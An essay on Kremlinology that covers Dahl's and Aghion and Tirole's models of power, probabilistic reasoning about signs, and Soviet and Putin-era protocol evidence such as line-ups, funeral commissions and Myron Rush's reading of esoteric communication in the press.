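# Kremlinology and the methods for inferring who really holds power in closed regimes

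## What it means to hold power, and why outsiders have to infer it

Kremlinology is the practice of inferring how power is distributed in the Soviet, and later the Russian, leadership from indirect public signs, such as who stands next to whom at a parade, how a newspaper prints a title, and who loses or gains a post. The word also applies to the same practice in other closed regimes. The study of the Chinese Communist Party's leadership is called Pekingology. Western analysts, scholars and journalists took up Kremlinology during the Cold War because Soviet leaders argued in private, announced their decisions as unanimous and allowed no independent press to report the arguments.

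A country's constitution and official titles do not reliably show who rules it. Joseph Stalin dominated the Soviet Union from the end of the 1920s but did not become head of government until May 1941. Mikhail Kalinin was head of state for most of that time and decided very little.

Stalin held power through the party, and most of the evidence Kremlinologists use concerns party bodies. A Soviet-style communist party holds a congress every few years, which elects a Central Committee. The Soviet Central Committee grew from a few dozen people to several hundred, including ministers, generals and provincial party bosses. The Central Committee elects a Politburo, a much smaller group that decides policy, and a Secretariat, which runs the party's staff and has a large say in appointments. The general secretary heads the Secretariat. The Chinese party has an even smaller body at the top, the Politburo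 Standing Committee. The Soviet Politburo was called the Presidium from 1952 to 1966, and the party's leader was called the "first secretary" from 1953 to 1966. The analyst Myron Rush read the capitalization of that title as a clue to Nikita Khrushchev's rise.

Authority formally flows upward from the party congress, but the leaders draw up the lists of candidates and the larger bodies vote for them. An outsider can therefore learn from the organization chart which offices are worth having, but little about who is using them. The formal structure can still affect who wins a power struggle. In June 1957 most of the Presidium's full members turned on Khrushchev, and he kept his post by getting the dispute moved to the Central Committee, where he had more supporters.

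### Dahl's measure, and why conflicts are the best evidence

*The Concept of Power*, published by the American political scientist Robert Dahl in 1957, starts from the everyday idea that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. An outsider who could see everything inside a regime would look for this. A policeman who sends all the drivers at a corner to the left has some power over them, but a man who stands there and "commands" them to keep to the right has none, because they would keep right anyway.

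Dahl turned this into a subtraction. Let p1 be the probability that B acts if A intervenes, and p2 the probability that B acts if A does not. The amount of A's power is then

M = p1 − p2.

Dahl gives the example of a student who has a one in a hundred chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl politely asks the student to read it, the chance stays at one in a hundred, so M, the change in probability, is 0. If he threatens to fail the student, the chance rises to 99 in a hundred, and M is 0.98. M can also be negative, as when a son goes swimming because his father asked him to mow the lawn. Dahl limited the definition to relations among people, although the subtraction doesn't require this.

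A measure of power always applies to a particular kind of decision. When Dahl and two colleagues ranked 34 United States senators by their influence between 1946 and 1954, Senator Millikin was in the top group on taxes and the bottom group on foreign policy. Similarly, a ruler may control the army but have little say over the harvest.

Outsiders struggle to estimate p2, the probability of the outcome without the ruler's intervention, because each decision happens once and nobody can rerun it without him. If the ruler, his colleagues and the generals all want the same treaty, the regime will sign it whoever is in charge, so an observer learns nothing about who holds power. If the colleagues are known to oppose the treaty, p2 is low because the treaty would probably have failed without the ruler's intervention. If the regime then signs it, the ruler very likely has power over that sort of question.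 A decision like this, on which the ruler's known wish differs from somebody else's, is a conflict case, and its outcome shows who prevailed. Dahl used the same comparison to rank senators. He counted Senator George as more powerful than Senator Knowland if bills passed more often with George in favour and Knowland against than the other way round.

Even this can mislead. A senator with no views of his own could guess how the majority will vote and vote with it. He would be on the winning side every time, so the ranking would put him at the top, when in fact the Senate has power over him. Dahl called this the problem of the chameleon. It matters a good deal more in a one-party state than in the Senate, because a ruler who waits to see where his colleagues are heading and then announces their decision as his own will look all-powerful. The remedy is to look at when each person took his position.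 Dahl thought that a full record of when each Soviet leader revealed his position on each issue would show a great deal about who was running things. But he could not get such a record even for the Senate, which publishes its votes. He had to treat each senator's vote as a stand-in for what the senator had done beforehand, and Kremlinologists mostly work with evidence that is even less direct.

The measure can also fail in the opposite direction, by understating power, because subordinates often act on what they think a powerful person wants before that person has done anything. Carl Friedrich discusses this as the "rule of anticipated reactions" in *Man and His Government*. It occurs in democracies too. *A Critique of the Elitist Theory of Democracy* describes how elected leaders shape policy to what they expect voters to want, without any direct communication between the two. In an invented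 example, a feared ruler's officials carry out his wish 95 times in 100 when he keeps silent, because they have guessed it, and 97 times in 100 when he gives an order. M is then 0.02, close to the zero recorded for a ruler whom everybody ignores. Some historians say that officials in Nazi Germany worked this way, without orders. For such a regime, the better question is what officials would do if they believed the ruler wanted something else. Outsiders can partly answer it when the ruler changes his mind, by watching whether the officials change course with him.

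The sociologist G. William Domhoff, a critic of Dahl, says that the probability equations never proved useful. That seems fair as a judgment of them as a tool for calculation, since nobody will compute M for a politburo. Dahl made the more modest claim that a clear definition shows how each practical measure is defective, and that is useful for studying closed regimes.

### Formal and real authority

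Dahl's measure does not explain how a ruler with every legal right to decide can decide little. The most useful model for explaining this comes from economics. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. The paper is mainly about firms, but its opening examples include a country's president, who controls only a few of the executive branch's decisions.

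The model has a principal, who holds formal authority, and an agent, who works for her. Several projects are possible, and at first neither knows which are good and which are disastrous. Each then puts effort into finding out. The principal learns everything with probability E and otherwise learns nothing; the agent does the same with probability e. The agent recommends a project, and the principal, who can always overrule him, makes the choice. If she has learned the facts, she picks her own favourite. If she has not, and he has, she approves what he proposes, because choosing blindly could be much worse. If neither has learned anything, nothing happens. The agent's choice therefore goes through on a rubber stamp with probability

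(1 − E)e.

If E = 0.6 and e = 0.5, the principal gets her favourite project 60% of the time. The agent gets his favourite 20% of the time (0.4 × 0.5), and no project goes ahead in the remaining 20% of cases. The agent therefore makes a quarter of the decisions that the organisation actually takes, although the principal signs all of them.

These probabilities can change. The agent works harder when the principal investigates less, because his findings are then more likely to determine the decision. Suppose that a ruler falls ill, E drops from 0.6 to 0.2, and an aide responds by raising e from 0.5 to 0.7 (the figures are invented). The aide's share of outcomes rises from 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, though nobody's title has changed. In the model, the principal also investigates less when the agent is diligent and their aims are close, so real authority tends to shift to trusted, hard-working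 subordinates. Overload has the same effect, as does urgency, because a principal with little time makes only a cursory check.

A leader who only rubber-stamps a subordinate's decisions may still be happy with them. In the simplest version of the model, only two projects are worth considering, and the principal (the leader) and the agent (the subordinate) prefer the same one with probability α. If α is 0.75, they disagree 25% of the time. If the agent gets their way in 20% of those disagreements, the principal would have chosen differently in only 5% of all cases. Disagreements are the best evidence of who holds power, but they are rare.

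Aghion and Tirole add two qualifications that matter when applying this to a regime. First, formal authority becomes quite useless to an ignorant principal only because they assume that she would take any serious project over none. If one of the serious projects would harm her, and the agent can prove which one it is, she can refuse to sign until he does. A poorly informed ruler who keeps the right to refuse may thus have more leverage than the formula implies. Second, one could measure real authority by counting how often the principal overrules the agent, but they warn that the count needs correcting for self-censorship, since an agent does not propose his favourite project if he knows she will reject it. A ruler who never overrules anyone may be powerless or may be so dominant that nobody tries, and the two look the same from outside.

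### Four hypotheses

An observer of any closed regime, then, has four broad possibilities to weigh. Each leads the observer to expect a different outcome when others oppose what the ruler wants.

| Hypothesis | Who has real authority | What to expect in a conflict case |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant ruler | The ruler | The ruler's wish prevails, even against everyone else in the regime |
| Collective leadership | A small group | The ruler wins some and loses some; no member regularly overrides the rest |
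| Figurehead for others | A person, faction or system behind the ruler | The ruler loses on anything the others care about, and signs the result |
| Nobody in control | No one | No one's wish predicts the outcome; offices contradict one another and orders lapse |

Real regimes may fit one row on foreign policy and another on the economy, and they move between rows over time.

The figurehead hypothesis needs stricter testing than the rest. In *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model*, Dahl (1958) pointed out that the claim that a hidden elite runs an American city or the whole country can be made to fit any evidence. If the visible leaders turn out not to rule, a proponent can posit a covert group behind them, and then another group behind that one. The way to avoid this is to name the supposed holder of power in advance, along with a decision that would count against the idea. Dahl complained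 that neither of the two best-known writers on hidden elites had tested his hypothesis on "an array of specific cases", a criticism that Domhoff quotes and disputes as unfair. Whether or not the criticism was fair, the same test is useful for regime watchers, because the claim that "the generals are really in charge" is not very informative until somebody specifies which generals and what they would have blocked.

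### How much a sign is worth

Suppose the ruler has not appeared in public for six weeks. An observer can use the likelihood ratio to judge how far this should shift their view. The ratio is how many times more probable such an absence is under one hypothesis than under another.

This example uses invented figures and considers only two hypotheses to keep the arithmetic short. Before the ruler's long absence, an observer gives a 10% chance that he is a figurehead and a 90% chance that he is dominant. A long absence is 30% likely if he is a figurehead and 15% likely if he is dominant, a likelihood ratio of 2. Among a hundred such regimes, ten would have figureheads and ninety would have dominant rulers. On average, three of the figureheads and 13.5 of the dominant rulers would have a long absence. Figureheads would therefore make up three of the 16.5 absent rulers, or 18%. The absence nearly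 doubles the probability that the ruler is a figurehead, but he is still much more likely to be dominant.

Now suppose the observer starts again from 10% and sees only a different sign, the regime reversing a policy against the ruler's known wish. Say this is 40% likely under a figurehead and 4% likely under a dominant ruler, a ratio of 10. Out of 100 regimes, 4 of the 10 with figureheads would show it, as would 3.6 of the 90 others, so the probability of a figurehead rises to 4 out of 7.6, or 53%. It rises this much even though fewer than half of figurehead regimes would show the reversal, as with the absence. A sign that is uncommon under a hypothesis can still be strong evidence for it if the sign is much rarer under the alternatives.

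An observer who sees both signs might multiply the ratios, 2 × 10 = 20, and get a probability of 69%. This is valid only if the signs are independent given the hypothesis, and here they may well not be. Pneumonia, for example, might keep a dominant ruler out of sight and also make him miss the meeting at which his colleagues reversed him.

The method's weak point is the source of its numbers. The 15% for absences requires a record of how often this ruler vanished when nobody doubted his control. The 4% for reversals assumes that the observer knows what the ruler wanted. If dominant rulers quietly retreat from their own policies and let subordinates take the credit or the blame, the true figure might be 20%. The ratio then falls to 2, and the reversal is no stronger evidence than the absence. Nobody has good data on these frequencies, so the percentages deserve little trust. But the exercise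 makes regime watchers consider how likely the same sign would be if their favourite theory were false, which is the question they most often skip.

### How the practice arose, and Conquest's defence of it

The first Kremlinologists were mostly exiles who knew the Soviet communists first-hand. According to Anthony D'Agostino's encyclopedia entry *Kremlinology*, the word dates from the last days of Stalin's rule, and such exiles were the most respected practitioners because factions fought in ideological language that outsiders found hard to follow. The most famous was Boris Nicolaevsky, a member of the Mensheviks, the socialist party that the Bolsheviks had suppressed. Another pioneer was Franz Borkenau, an Austrian writer and former communist.

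Nicolaevsky's best-known text, the *Letter of an Old Bolshevik* (1936), shows the strengths and the dangers of the early work. It presumably drew on conversations in Paris with Nikolai Bukharin, one of Stalin's defeated rivals. The letter traced the purges to a 1932 dispute over an anti-Stalin programme by the party official Martemyan Ryutin. Nicolaevsky had embellished the letter with material from elsewhere, and some historians later rejected it as spurious and even denied that Ryutin's programme existed. The programme's full text came out under Mikhail Gorbachev, and D'Agostino reports that it read much as Nicolaevsky had described it.

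Governments assigned staff to this work. According to the CIA's foreword to *The CAESAR, POLO, and ESAU Papers*, the agency assigned a few analysts to Project CAESAR in 1952 to study everything available on the members of the Soviet leadership. Their first working paper, in July 1953, dealt with the "Doctors' Plot", Stalin's last public accusation of treason, against a group of Kremlin physicians. POLO followed in 1956 for the Chinese leadership and ESAU in 1959 for relations between the two countries. The staff began with three or four senior specialists and later grew to about eight. Its papers needed no agreement from other offices, so an analyst could argue an unpopular view at length. Ray Cline, the official who set up the expanded group, credited it with charting the Sino-Soviet split despite "furious" opposition elsewhere. Cline was praising his own creation, but the split was real.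 The CIA abolished the staff in 1973. A later CIA booklet dates the public release of the papers to June 2007. The 147 released papers run to over 11,000 pages, and the agency has held some others back.

By then the practice had long had critics, who complained mainly that it reduces politics to personalities. Sir William Hayter, a former British ambassador in Moscow, made this point against the historian Robert Conquest, whose *Power and Policy in the USSR* (1961) was a large Kremlinological study. Hayter objected that Conquest had described the 1956 party congress at great length without mentioning its revised doctrines on the inevitability of war and the parliamentary road to socialism. Others felt that the approach ignored the large social and economic forces that really move a country.

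In his reply, *In Defence of Kremlinology*, written in 1962, Robert Conquest did not deny those forces but argued that they had no direct political expression in the Soviet Union. Social classes had no free elections, parties or unions through which to act, so their discontent was only one of several influences on the small group at the centre. Stalin had collectivised agriculture against the wishes of the population and the tendencies of the economy, and Conquest took this as evidence of how much a few people could do. He compared Kremlinology to the work of Lewis Namier, who transformed the study of eighteenth-century British politics by examining its few hundred participants one by one.

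Working only from published facts, Conquest had concluded in his book that Khrushchev's Secret Speech against Stalin at the 1956 congress was a late and reluctant compromise, and that one side may have forced it by threatening to appeal to the Central Committee or the congress. Khrushchev later told another congress that Molotov, Malenkov and others had resisted until he and his allies threatened to put the matter to the delegates. The match is impressive, but Khrushchev had won the power struggle and was attacking those same men when he gave this account, and it is one of several cases that Conquest himself chose to cite.

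Conquest's general point seems right for the regime he was describing, but it is weaker wherever provinces, firms or armies can act for themselves. He conceded that the research was too thin and seldom reached below the Presidium or, at most, the Central Committee. He also argued that Soviet leaders used policies as weapons in a struggle over posts, which makes the work harder than his defence suggests. Stalin attacked the party's left as a moderate, then, after beating it, adopted its policies to use against the right. Khrushchev did much the same to Malenkov. If leaders behave this way, their public positions are weak evidence of what they want, and what an outsider believes is a conflict case may be a manoeuvre.

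## Reading line-ups, photographs and the order of names

Soviet leaders' speeches were a poor guide to what they wanted, so Kremlinologists put much of their effort into studying how officials ranked the leaders in public. The encyclopedia entry *Kremlinology* calls such rankings "protocol evidence". It includes who stands where, who is missing from a photograph and whose name comes first in a list.

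A careful analyst works through it in this order:

1. Record what normally happens at this kind of event: who attends, where they stand, and whether lists follow rank or the alphabet. A parade has a different baseline from a night at the theatre.
2. Note exactly what has changed.
3. List the innocent explanations, such as illness, travel or an organiser's switch to alphabetical order.
4. Look for a second sign that doesn't depend on the first. Ten newspapers printing the same official list count as one sign.
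5. Only then estimate how much likelier a promotion or a fall has become.

### What each kind of evidence measured

On 1 May and 7 November the leaders reviewed parades from the top of Lenin's mausoleum in Red Square. The economist Anders Åslund wrote in The American Interest in 2016 that in Stalin's time the world usually learned of ousters from these parades, because the newspapers printed photographs of the whole party elite. An observer could compare a man's distance from the leader with his place six months before. Åslund wondered how the organisers arranged the line-up, so he went to a reception for the prime minister, Nikolai Ryzhkov, in 1987. When Ryzhkov arrived, the senior officials quickly put themselves in the correct order. Without a free press, junior officials probably also used the line-up to judge whose instructions to take most seriously.

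Officials hung the leaders' portraits on public buildings in the same order of rank, and marchers carried them on the big holidays, so an observer could check the ranking in any large town, even one the leaders never visited. Local organisers sometimes had to guess. The CIA's *Death of Stalin*, one of the CAESAR papers, repeats a Bulgarian communist's story that in 1953 his government replaced Stalin's portraits with those of Georgy Malenkov, the new Soviet premier, and the Soviet embassy had Stalin's put back. The story is hearsay, but it shows why a portrait in Sofia is weaker evidence than one in Moscow.

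A list of names probably reveals rank if it isn't alphabetical, though the compiler may have ordered it by length of service. *Russian Seniorities Studied*, an April 1966 press report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, compared the new Politburo list with the members' length of service. Dmitry Polyansky was listed below Andrei Kirilenko despite having served longer. That might have meant a slight demotion for Polyansky, although observers in Moscow warned against making much of it. A switch from ranked to alphabetical lists can suggest that the leaders want to look like equals or cannot agree on an order.

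Soviet leaders gave campaign speeches before elections to the Supreme Soviet, the nominal parliament, even though each seat had only one candidate. They spoke in rising order of rank, with the general secretary last, just before polling day. The order of speeches could therefore show which men ranked higher when they stood side by side in the back row of a photograph.

Leaders also signed the obituaries of prominent officials. The number and seniority of the signatures indicated the dead official's standing, and their order gave another ranking of the surviving leaders. A missing signature was harder to explain away than an absence from a platform, because a leader who was ill or abroad could still add his name.

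A single photograph is an unreliable guide to rank. Photographs in *Pravda*, the party newspaper, showed Khrushchev in the second row at Stalin's coffin on 7 March 1953, farther from Malenkov than anyone else in that row. In the next day's picture he stood third from Stalin's head, behind Malenkov and Lavrenti Beria, the security chief. The historian Joshua Rubenstein, in *The Last Days of Stalin*, suggests that the leaders may have reconsidered his place, but his place on the first day may also have meant little. The CIA's *USSR National Affairs Death of Brezhnev* (1982) recorded where the top three stood at Brezhnev's burial that year and put the others behind them "in no clear order". Aspaturian (1965), in *New Power Struggle in the Kremlin*, tried to rank the leadership from one group photograph, partly by a quantitative method, and called his conclusions "substantially inconclusive".

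### Beria's absence from the opera

On the evening of 27 June 1953 the Soviet leaders went to the Bolshoi Theatre to see *The Decembrists*, a new opera about the officers' rising of 1825. Beria, who ranked second in the Presidium, was absent. According to a 1953 article in the Marxists Internet Archive, newspapers across the country received a report of the visit the next day, which was unusual for such minor news.

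The CIA's *Soviet Leadership*, a set of briefing notes dated 1 July 1953, applied this method before outsiders knew that Beria had fallen. Eleven of the Presidium's fourteen men, including alternates, attended. One absentee, Leonid Melnikov, had just lost his post as party chief in Ukraine, and another, Mir Jafar Bagirov, was probably in Azerbaijan, which he ran. Beria's absence had no such obvious explanation. It could prove "extremely significant", since his colleagues might be blaming his security system for the recent riots in East Germany. But leaders often missed such occasions, and he might have gone to Germany to inspect things himself. The choice of new security ministers in the Soviet republics also suggested that he had kept his power throughout June. *Soviet Leadership* concluded that it was too early to tell and that the agency was watching for other signs.

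That caution was reasonable. Three of the fourteen members were missing, so suppose that an ordinary member skips such an evening one time in five, while a man who has fallen always does. An absence is then five times as likely if the man has fallen. If the chance of Beria falling in any given week was 2% (an invented figure), his absence raises it to only about 9%. According to Time's *Purge of the Purger*, tanks and truckloads of soldiers also sped down a Moscow boulevard at 5 p.m. that day, which was rare enough for foreign diplomats to take note. If that was also five times as likely during a purge, and independent of the absence, the two signs together raise the chance to about one in three.

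According to Deutscher's *The Kremlin Triumvirs* (1953), the world was amazed when the Soviet news agency announced Beria's fall on 10 July. In August the Supreme Soviet revealed that the decree dismissing him was dated 26 June. The CIA's *Purge of L.P. Beria* (1954) took this as the approximate date of his arrest, and the archives later confirmed it. The empty seat was therefore a real sign of his arrest the day before. The evidence that pointed the other way was also accurate but out of date, because Beria had influenced those appointments while he was still free.

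The same notes include a bolder but incorrect inference from somebody's presence. Vyacheslav Malyshev, an industrial minister, was at the opera and Melnikov was not, which suggested that Malyshev had taken Melnikov's place in the Presidium.

### The altered photograph of Malenkov

On 10 March 1953, the day after Stalin's funeral, *Pravda* printed a picture of Malenkov with Stalin and Mao Zedong. The paper had published the original, which showed the signing of the Sino-Soviet treaty, in February 1950. According to Rubenstein, the original showed eighteen men, with Malenkov in profile at the far right. An editor had removed the other fifteen, including Molotov, Beria and Khrushchev, who were all alive and in office.

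The photograph ended several days of publicity for Malenkov. *Pravda* had quoted his speeches in the heavy black type it previously kept for Stalin, and had shown him addressing the last party congress with only Stalin visible behind him. After the funeral, Soviet radio rebroadcast his oration about as often as Beria's and Molotov's combined. Readers could easily conclude that Malenkov alone was taking Stalin's place.

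Several communist publications abroad treated Malenkov as the new leader. Time's *Watch on the Wall* reported that the New York *Daily Worker* had begun to write of "the Malenkov government". The April issue of the American party's journal, *Political Affairs*, carried a lead article titled "Malenkov at the Helm" and printed his funeral speech without the other two. By the time it came out, the campaign to promote him was over. *Pravda*'s editorial articles did not quote him once from 11 March to the end of the month, and on 17 March the paper wrote of a government headed by Stalin's "pupils and comrades". On 14 March the Central Committee had released Malenkov from the party Secretariat, though outsiders did not learn of this for another six days.

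Western officials did better. The CIA found that their comments generally agreed that no single leader had the stature to take over Stalin's role, and most expected several men to share power. The reorganisation decree announced on 7 March gave them evidence from outside the publicity campaign. Most observers had expected Malenkov to get Stalin's old title of general secretary, but the decree neither gave it to him nor mentioned him in connection with the Secretariat. The photograph, the quotations and the heavy type all came from the same central press within about a week, so together they amounted to a single piece of evidence.

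The CIA and Rubenstein both treat the picture as Malenkov's own bid for power. They may be right, but an editor eager to please the new premier could also have produced it. Either way, the picture is evidence of what somebody at *Pravda* thought he could get away with, and Malenkov's colleagues had not agreed to it.

### Who buried the last leader

Kremlinologists came to treat the chairman of a dead leader's funeral commission as the heir. The job itself gave him little power, but the Politburo had to fill it quickly, and the chairman would have a leading part in a ceremony watched around the world.

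Three times in a row, the man who chaired a Soviet leader's funeral commission became the next general secretary. Yuri Andropov chaired Brezhnev's in 1982, as Time's *Changing the Guard* noted, Konstantin Chernenko chaired Andropov's in 1984, and Mikhail Gorbachev chaired Chernenko's in 1985. Other readings of the succession were less accurate. *The End of the Brezhnev Era* (Duch, 1984) points out that popular commentators were still predicting in the autumn of 1982 that Kirilenko would succeed Brezhnev, although a series of setbacks had ended his chances at the end of 1981. In 1984 many people expected Gorbachev to succeed Andropov, and according to Country Studies, Western experts had thought that Andropov was grooming him for the job.

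Three successes are weak evidence, because a rule that is right only 60% of the time will be right three times running in about 22% of cases (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). The earlier funerals fit the rule less well. Felix Dzerzhinsky, the secret police chief, chaired Lenin's funeral commission in 1924 and was never a serious contender for the leadership. Khrushchev chaired Stalin's in 1953, while Malenkov became premier and headed the Presidium list. Khrushchev beat Malenkov within two years, so 1953 can count as a success in hindsight, but anyone who used the rule that March to work out who was leading the government would have picked Khrushchev instead of Malenkov.

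The funeral commission rule also gave very little warning, helping outsiders learn of a decision only a day or two early, or a few hours early in 1985. By Duch's account, the Politburo settled on Andropov on the evening of 10 November 1982, the day Brezhnev died, and the Central Committee ratified the choice days later. Chernenko died at 7.20 p.m. on 10 March 1985. The minutes in the National Security Archive's *Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU* (1985) list Gorbachev as chairman of the next day's meeting, and he was general secretary by that evening.

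A less famous sign, the choice of closing speaker at the party meeting that picked a new leader, gave more notice of who would come next. Chernenko gave the closing address at the meeting that chose Andropov, and Gorbachev gave it at the meeting that chose Chernenko, according to Time's *Konstantin Ustinovich Chernenko*. Each became the next leader more than a year later. Gorbachev also stood at Chernenko's right when the leaders paid their respects to Andropov. With only two cases, this may be a coincidence, but when a new leader is old and ill, outsiders arguably most need to know how the runners-up rank.

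### Recognised rank and real authority

All these signs show recognised rank, the place that the leaders have agreed to give a colleague in public. This can be far from real authority, as it was in the Presidium list of March 1953. Kliment Voroshilov came fourth and became head of state, although Rubenstein writes that he had lost all real power after the Red Army's failures against Finland in the winter of 1939. His high place honoured an old comrade of Stalin's but gave him little to do. Khrushchev came fifth, yet he was first secretary by September and soon the most powerful man in the country.

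Khrushchev's new assignment was also hard to interpret. He gave up the leadership of the Moscow party to "concentrate" on work in the Central Committee. Rubenstein writes that Khrushchev seemed to be losing influence, but the CIA's analysts inferred from the wording that he had "apparently been upgraded". The analysts were right, because the work was in the Secretariat, which controlled appointments. They considered what the job would let him do, which they could not have learned from his position in the line-up.

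People may also appear at ceremonies because of who their parents are. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes the children of Putin's associates as "princes and princesses" who may hold no influential post but must be "presented" at major events under the rules of court. A line-up also ranks only the people in it. A former Kremlinologist recalls in the Kyiv Post that many of his colleagues followed Moscow closely but were unprepared for the forces outside it that broke up the Soviet Union.

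### Seating at Putin's meetings

The Kremlin now publishes far more pictures than *Pravda* ever did, but they provide a less stable baseline for comparison. When Putin met forty businessmen in 2017, officials seated the guests alphabetically, as Radio Svoboda's *От А до Ч* ("From A to Ch") reported. The banker Petr Aven therefore sat close to Putin, while Igor Sechin, the head of the state oil company Rosneft, sat farther away. Only the guest list and the few guests placed beside Putin and his ministers could still suggest status. The date of a picture also needs checking. RFE/RL (2026) used a plant visible in Putin's office to show that state television had presented older meetings as that day's news, and counted at least 18 uses of pre-recorded footage in 2025.

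In 2016 Åslund used seating to argue that the liberal economist Alexei Kudrin was making no progress, since he sat below a hardline adviser. He also inferred that Sergei Ivanov, Putin's chief of staff, was the Kremlin's number two, because he had sat closest to Putin since 2011. Åslund was probably right about Ivanov's rank, but the seating did not indicate that Putin would sack Ivanov that August. Åslund then forecast, based on the membership of the Security Council, that Putin would "sooner or later be ousted" unless he quickly changed its membership or made it unimportant. Ten years later Putin was still president, but the forecast had no deadline, and its conditions were loose enough that one could argue Putin had met them.

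Sergei Lavrov, the foreign minister, is a more recent case. On 5 November 2025 Putin told the Security Council to draft proposals for a possible nuclear weapons test, and Lavrov was the only permanent member missing. A Sky News article, reposted by Black Country Radio, compared studying footage of the meeting to Soviet parade-watching, and its headline suggested that he might have lost his seat at the top table. He missed other important events that month, according to Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *Putin-Style Purges* (2026), and rumours of his resignation spread. On 30 November 2026 the Russian state outlet Sputnik Türkiye was still calling him foreign minister, so anyone who had predicted his dismissal from the footage had been wrong for at least a year. He could have kept the title and lost influence, but to test that, observers would have had to say beforehand which decisions he would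 no longer control.

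## Reading official texts for hidden messages

Myron Rush used the term "esoteric communication" for a message hidden in an official text, meant for insiders and missed by ordinary readers. He had monitored the Soviet press for the CIA before joining the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in 1955. In *A Neglected Source of Evidence* (1958), he complained that people in the West searched hundreds of copies of *Pravda* for clues to Khrushchev's status and might still overlook a new capital letter in his title. Such a change was easier to miss than Beria's empty seat at the opera, which Western newspapers had puzzled over.

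### Why rivals signal through the press

A Soviet leader who wanted a colleague's job needed supporters but could not seek them openly, because the party treated that as "anti-party" activity. Rush (1957), in *Khrushchev and the Stalin Succession*, argued that power had spread appreciably beyond the top leaders since Stalin's death. The people worth winning over were the officials just below them, many of whom sat on the Central Committee. These officials had to decide whom to back, and it was dangerous for them to ask around.

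An altered phrase in *Pravda* reached all the paper's readers at once. Those who followed such changes could see who was gaining power, and the leader behind the change could deny that it meant anything. Myron Rush traced this habit of indirect communication to the years before the revolution, when the Bolsheviks had to get their writing past the tsar's censors.

Leaders, as well as their rivals, can send hidden messages. Rush thought the most important ones in Stalin's last years were Stalin's own pronouncements, which he delivered in the style of an oracle. An analyst who finds a coded text therefore still has to work out whether it is a rival's bid for power or an instruction from the leader.

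### The telegram and the capital letter

On 3 November 1955 the Soviet press published a telegram from Keith Holyoake, a New Zealand minister, that addressed Khrushchev as "general secretary". That had been Stalin's title, and Khrushchev was only first secretary. Holyoake's mistake mattered only because Soviet editors had printed it. Rush hypothesized that Khrushchev was using the error to claim Stalin's old office and its powers.

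Rush then worked out what else should be true if Khrushchev wanted the office. Stalin's title would probably have been a highly sensitive subject since his death, and Khrushchev's own title even more so. Soviet publications should therefore have handled both in unusual ways. Rush noted that the hypothesis would have become less credible if they had treated Stalin's title the same way before and after his death and had left Khrushchev's alone.

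A few weeks of searching turned up five finds. Rush gave the exact references for several of them in *Esoteric Communication in Soviet Politics* (1959). The right-hand column below lists explanations that do not involve Khrushchev's ambitions.

| What Rush found | Another possible reason |
|---|---|
| Stalin's obituaries did not mention that he had been general secretary | The press had seldom used the title in his last years |
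| Soviet newspapers did not mention the title once between his death and the telegram | The same |
| A dictionary of 1953 and another of 1955 disagreed on whether he had kept the post until he died or left it in October 1952 | The compilers did not know, because nobody had announced what happened to the post |
| From 27 May 1955 *Pravda* called Khrushchev "First secretary" instead of "first secretary" | The paper had changed its house style |
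| Weeks after the telegram, the party journal *Kommunist* referred to Stalin's time as general secretary, for the first time since his death | The article happened to need the fact |

Rush's method was hypothesis testing. He committed to a claim and derived its consequences before looking for them. He thought an analyst who just read the Soviet press hoping to find a message would miss the subtlest ones.

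Some of the finds are weak evidence. Rush himself mentions that Soviet publications usually called Stalin "secretary", without the "general". If they seldom used the full title while he was alive, its absence for two and a half years after his death is not very surprising under any hypothesis. The obituaries are slightly stronger evidence because they reviewed his whole career.

Rush's deductions were also loose. He expected to find something relevant but had no particular thing in mind, so he counted both silence about Stalin's title and the end of that silence as signs of sensitivity. Searches like this can turn up patterns by chance. Suppose an analyst checks 20 details of how newspapers treat the leaders, and each has a 5% chance of changing in some suggestive way for reasons unrelated to the leadership (the figures are invented). The chance of at least one such change is 1 − 0.95²⁰,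 or about 64%. An analyst who checked 100 details would expect five. Rush's search was narrower, since his finds all concerned the two titles he had picked out beforehand. But he listed only his successes, so a reader can't tell how many other places he looked.

The capital letter looks like the strongest find. Rush thought the Central Committee had confirmed it by electing Khrushchev "first secretary" in September 1953 and "First secretary" in February 1956. However, his source for the 1956 wording was *Pravda*'s printed announcement, which appeared nine months after the paper had changed its practice. A new house style could explain both the earlier change and the 1956 capital. An obvious check would be whether *Pravda* began to capitalise other officials' titles in the same week as Khrushchev's.

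Rush considered later events a better test in some ways, and they did favor Khrushchev. He became premier in March 1958 and listed his party title before his government one, whereas Stalin and Malenkov had put the government title first. In 1955 Khrushchev had lacked a dictator's bearing, and his colleagues had shown him no special deference in front of Western officials. Many observers had therefore believed that he merely spoke for a collective leadership, but by 1958 that view was hard to defend.

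But Khrushchev's rise does not show that the capital letter was a message. Anyone who knew that he ran the Secretariat and that Malenkov had resigned as premier in February 1955 could have predicted it without looking at titles. The most specific part of Rush's hypothesis also failed, because Khrushchev never became general secretary. By 1958 Rush was instead treating "First secretary" as the symbol of Khrushchev's special position. That may be correct, but a reading that the analyst can revise in this way is difficult to refute.

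### The reviewer's objection

The CIA's journal reviewed Rush's book *The Rise of Khrushchev* one issue before his article appeared. According to Rush, the reviewer wrote that the book tracked the "ups and downs" of Khrushchev's fortunes through "first secretary", "First Secretary" and "First secretary". Rush replied that he had inferred only two rises and no falls, and that the version with two capitals had appeared just twice, a few days apart. His reply answers the charge that he invented ups and downs, but it doesn't establish how often a variant must appear before it counts as a message.

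The reviewer also called the method "content analysis" and suggested that analysts could draw inferences from the symbols separately, then compare them with inferences from other sources. Rush thought this logically impossible, since nobody can interpret a capital letter without some prior view of who is competing for what. He seems right, but that means the symbols are less independent as evidence than they look. If an analyst reads the capital letter as a promotion because he already believes Khrushchev is rising, then cites it as further proof of the rise, he has counted his original belief twice.

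Rush suggested a safeguard. He imagined a specialist who, in December 1955, brings the telegram to a colleague responsible for the overall estimate of Soviet politics. The colleague believes that Khrushchev is content to be a spokesman. He may keep that view, but he has to explain plausibly how the telegram and the related evidence fit it. If he can't, he should trust it less. This is an informal use of the likelihood ratio. It is fair only if the specialist accepts that an ordinary explanation, such as a careless editor, can be plausible too.

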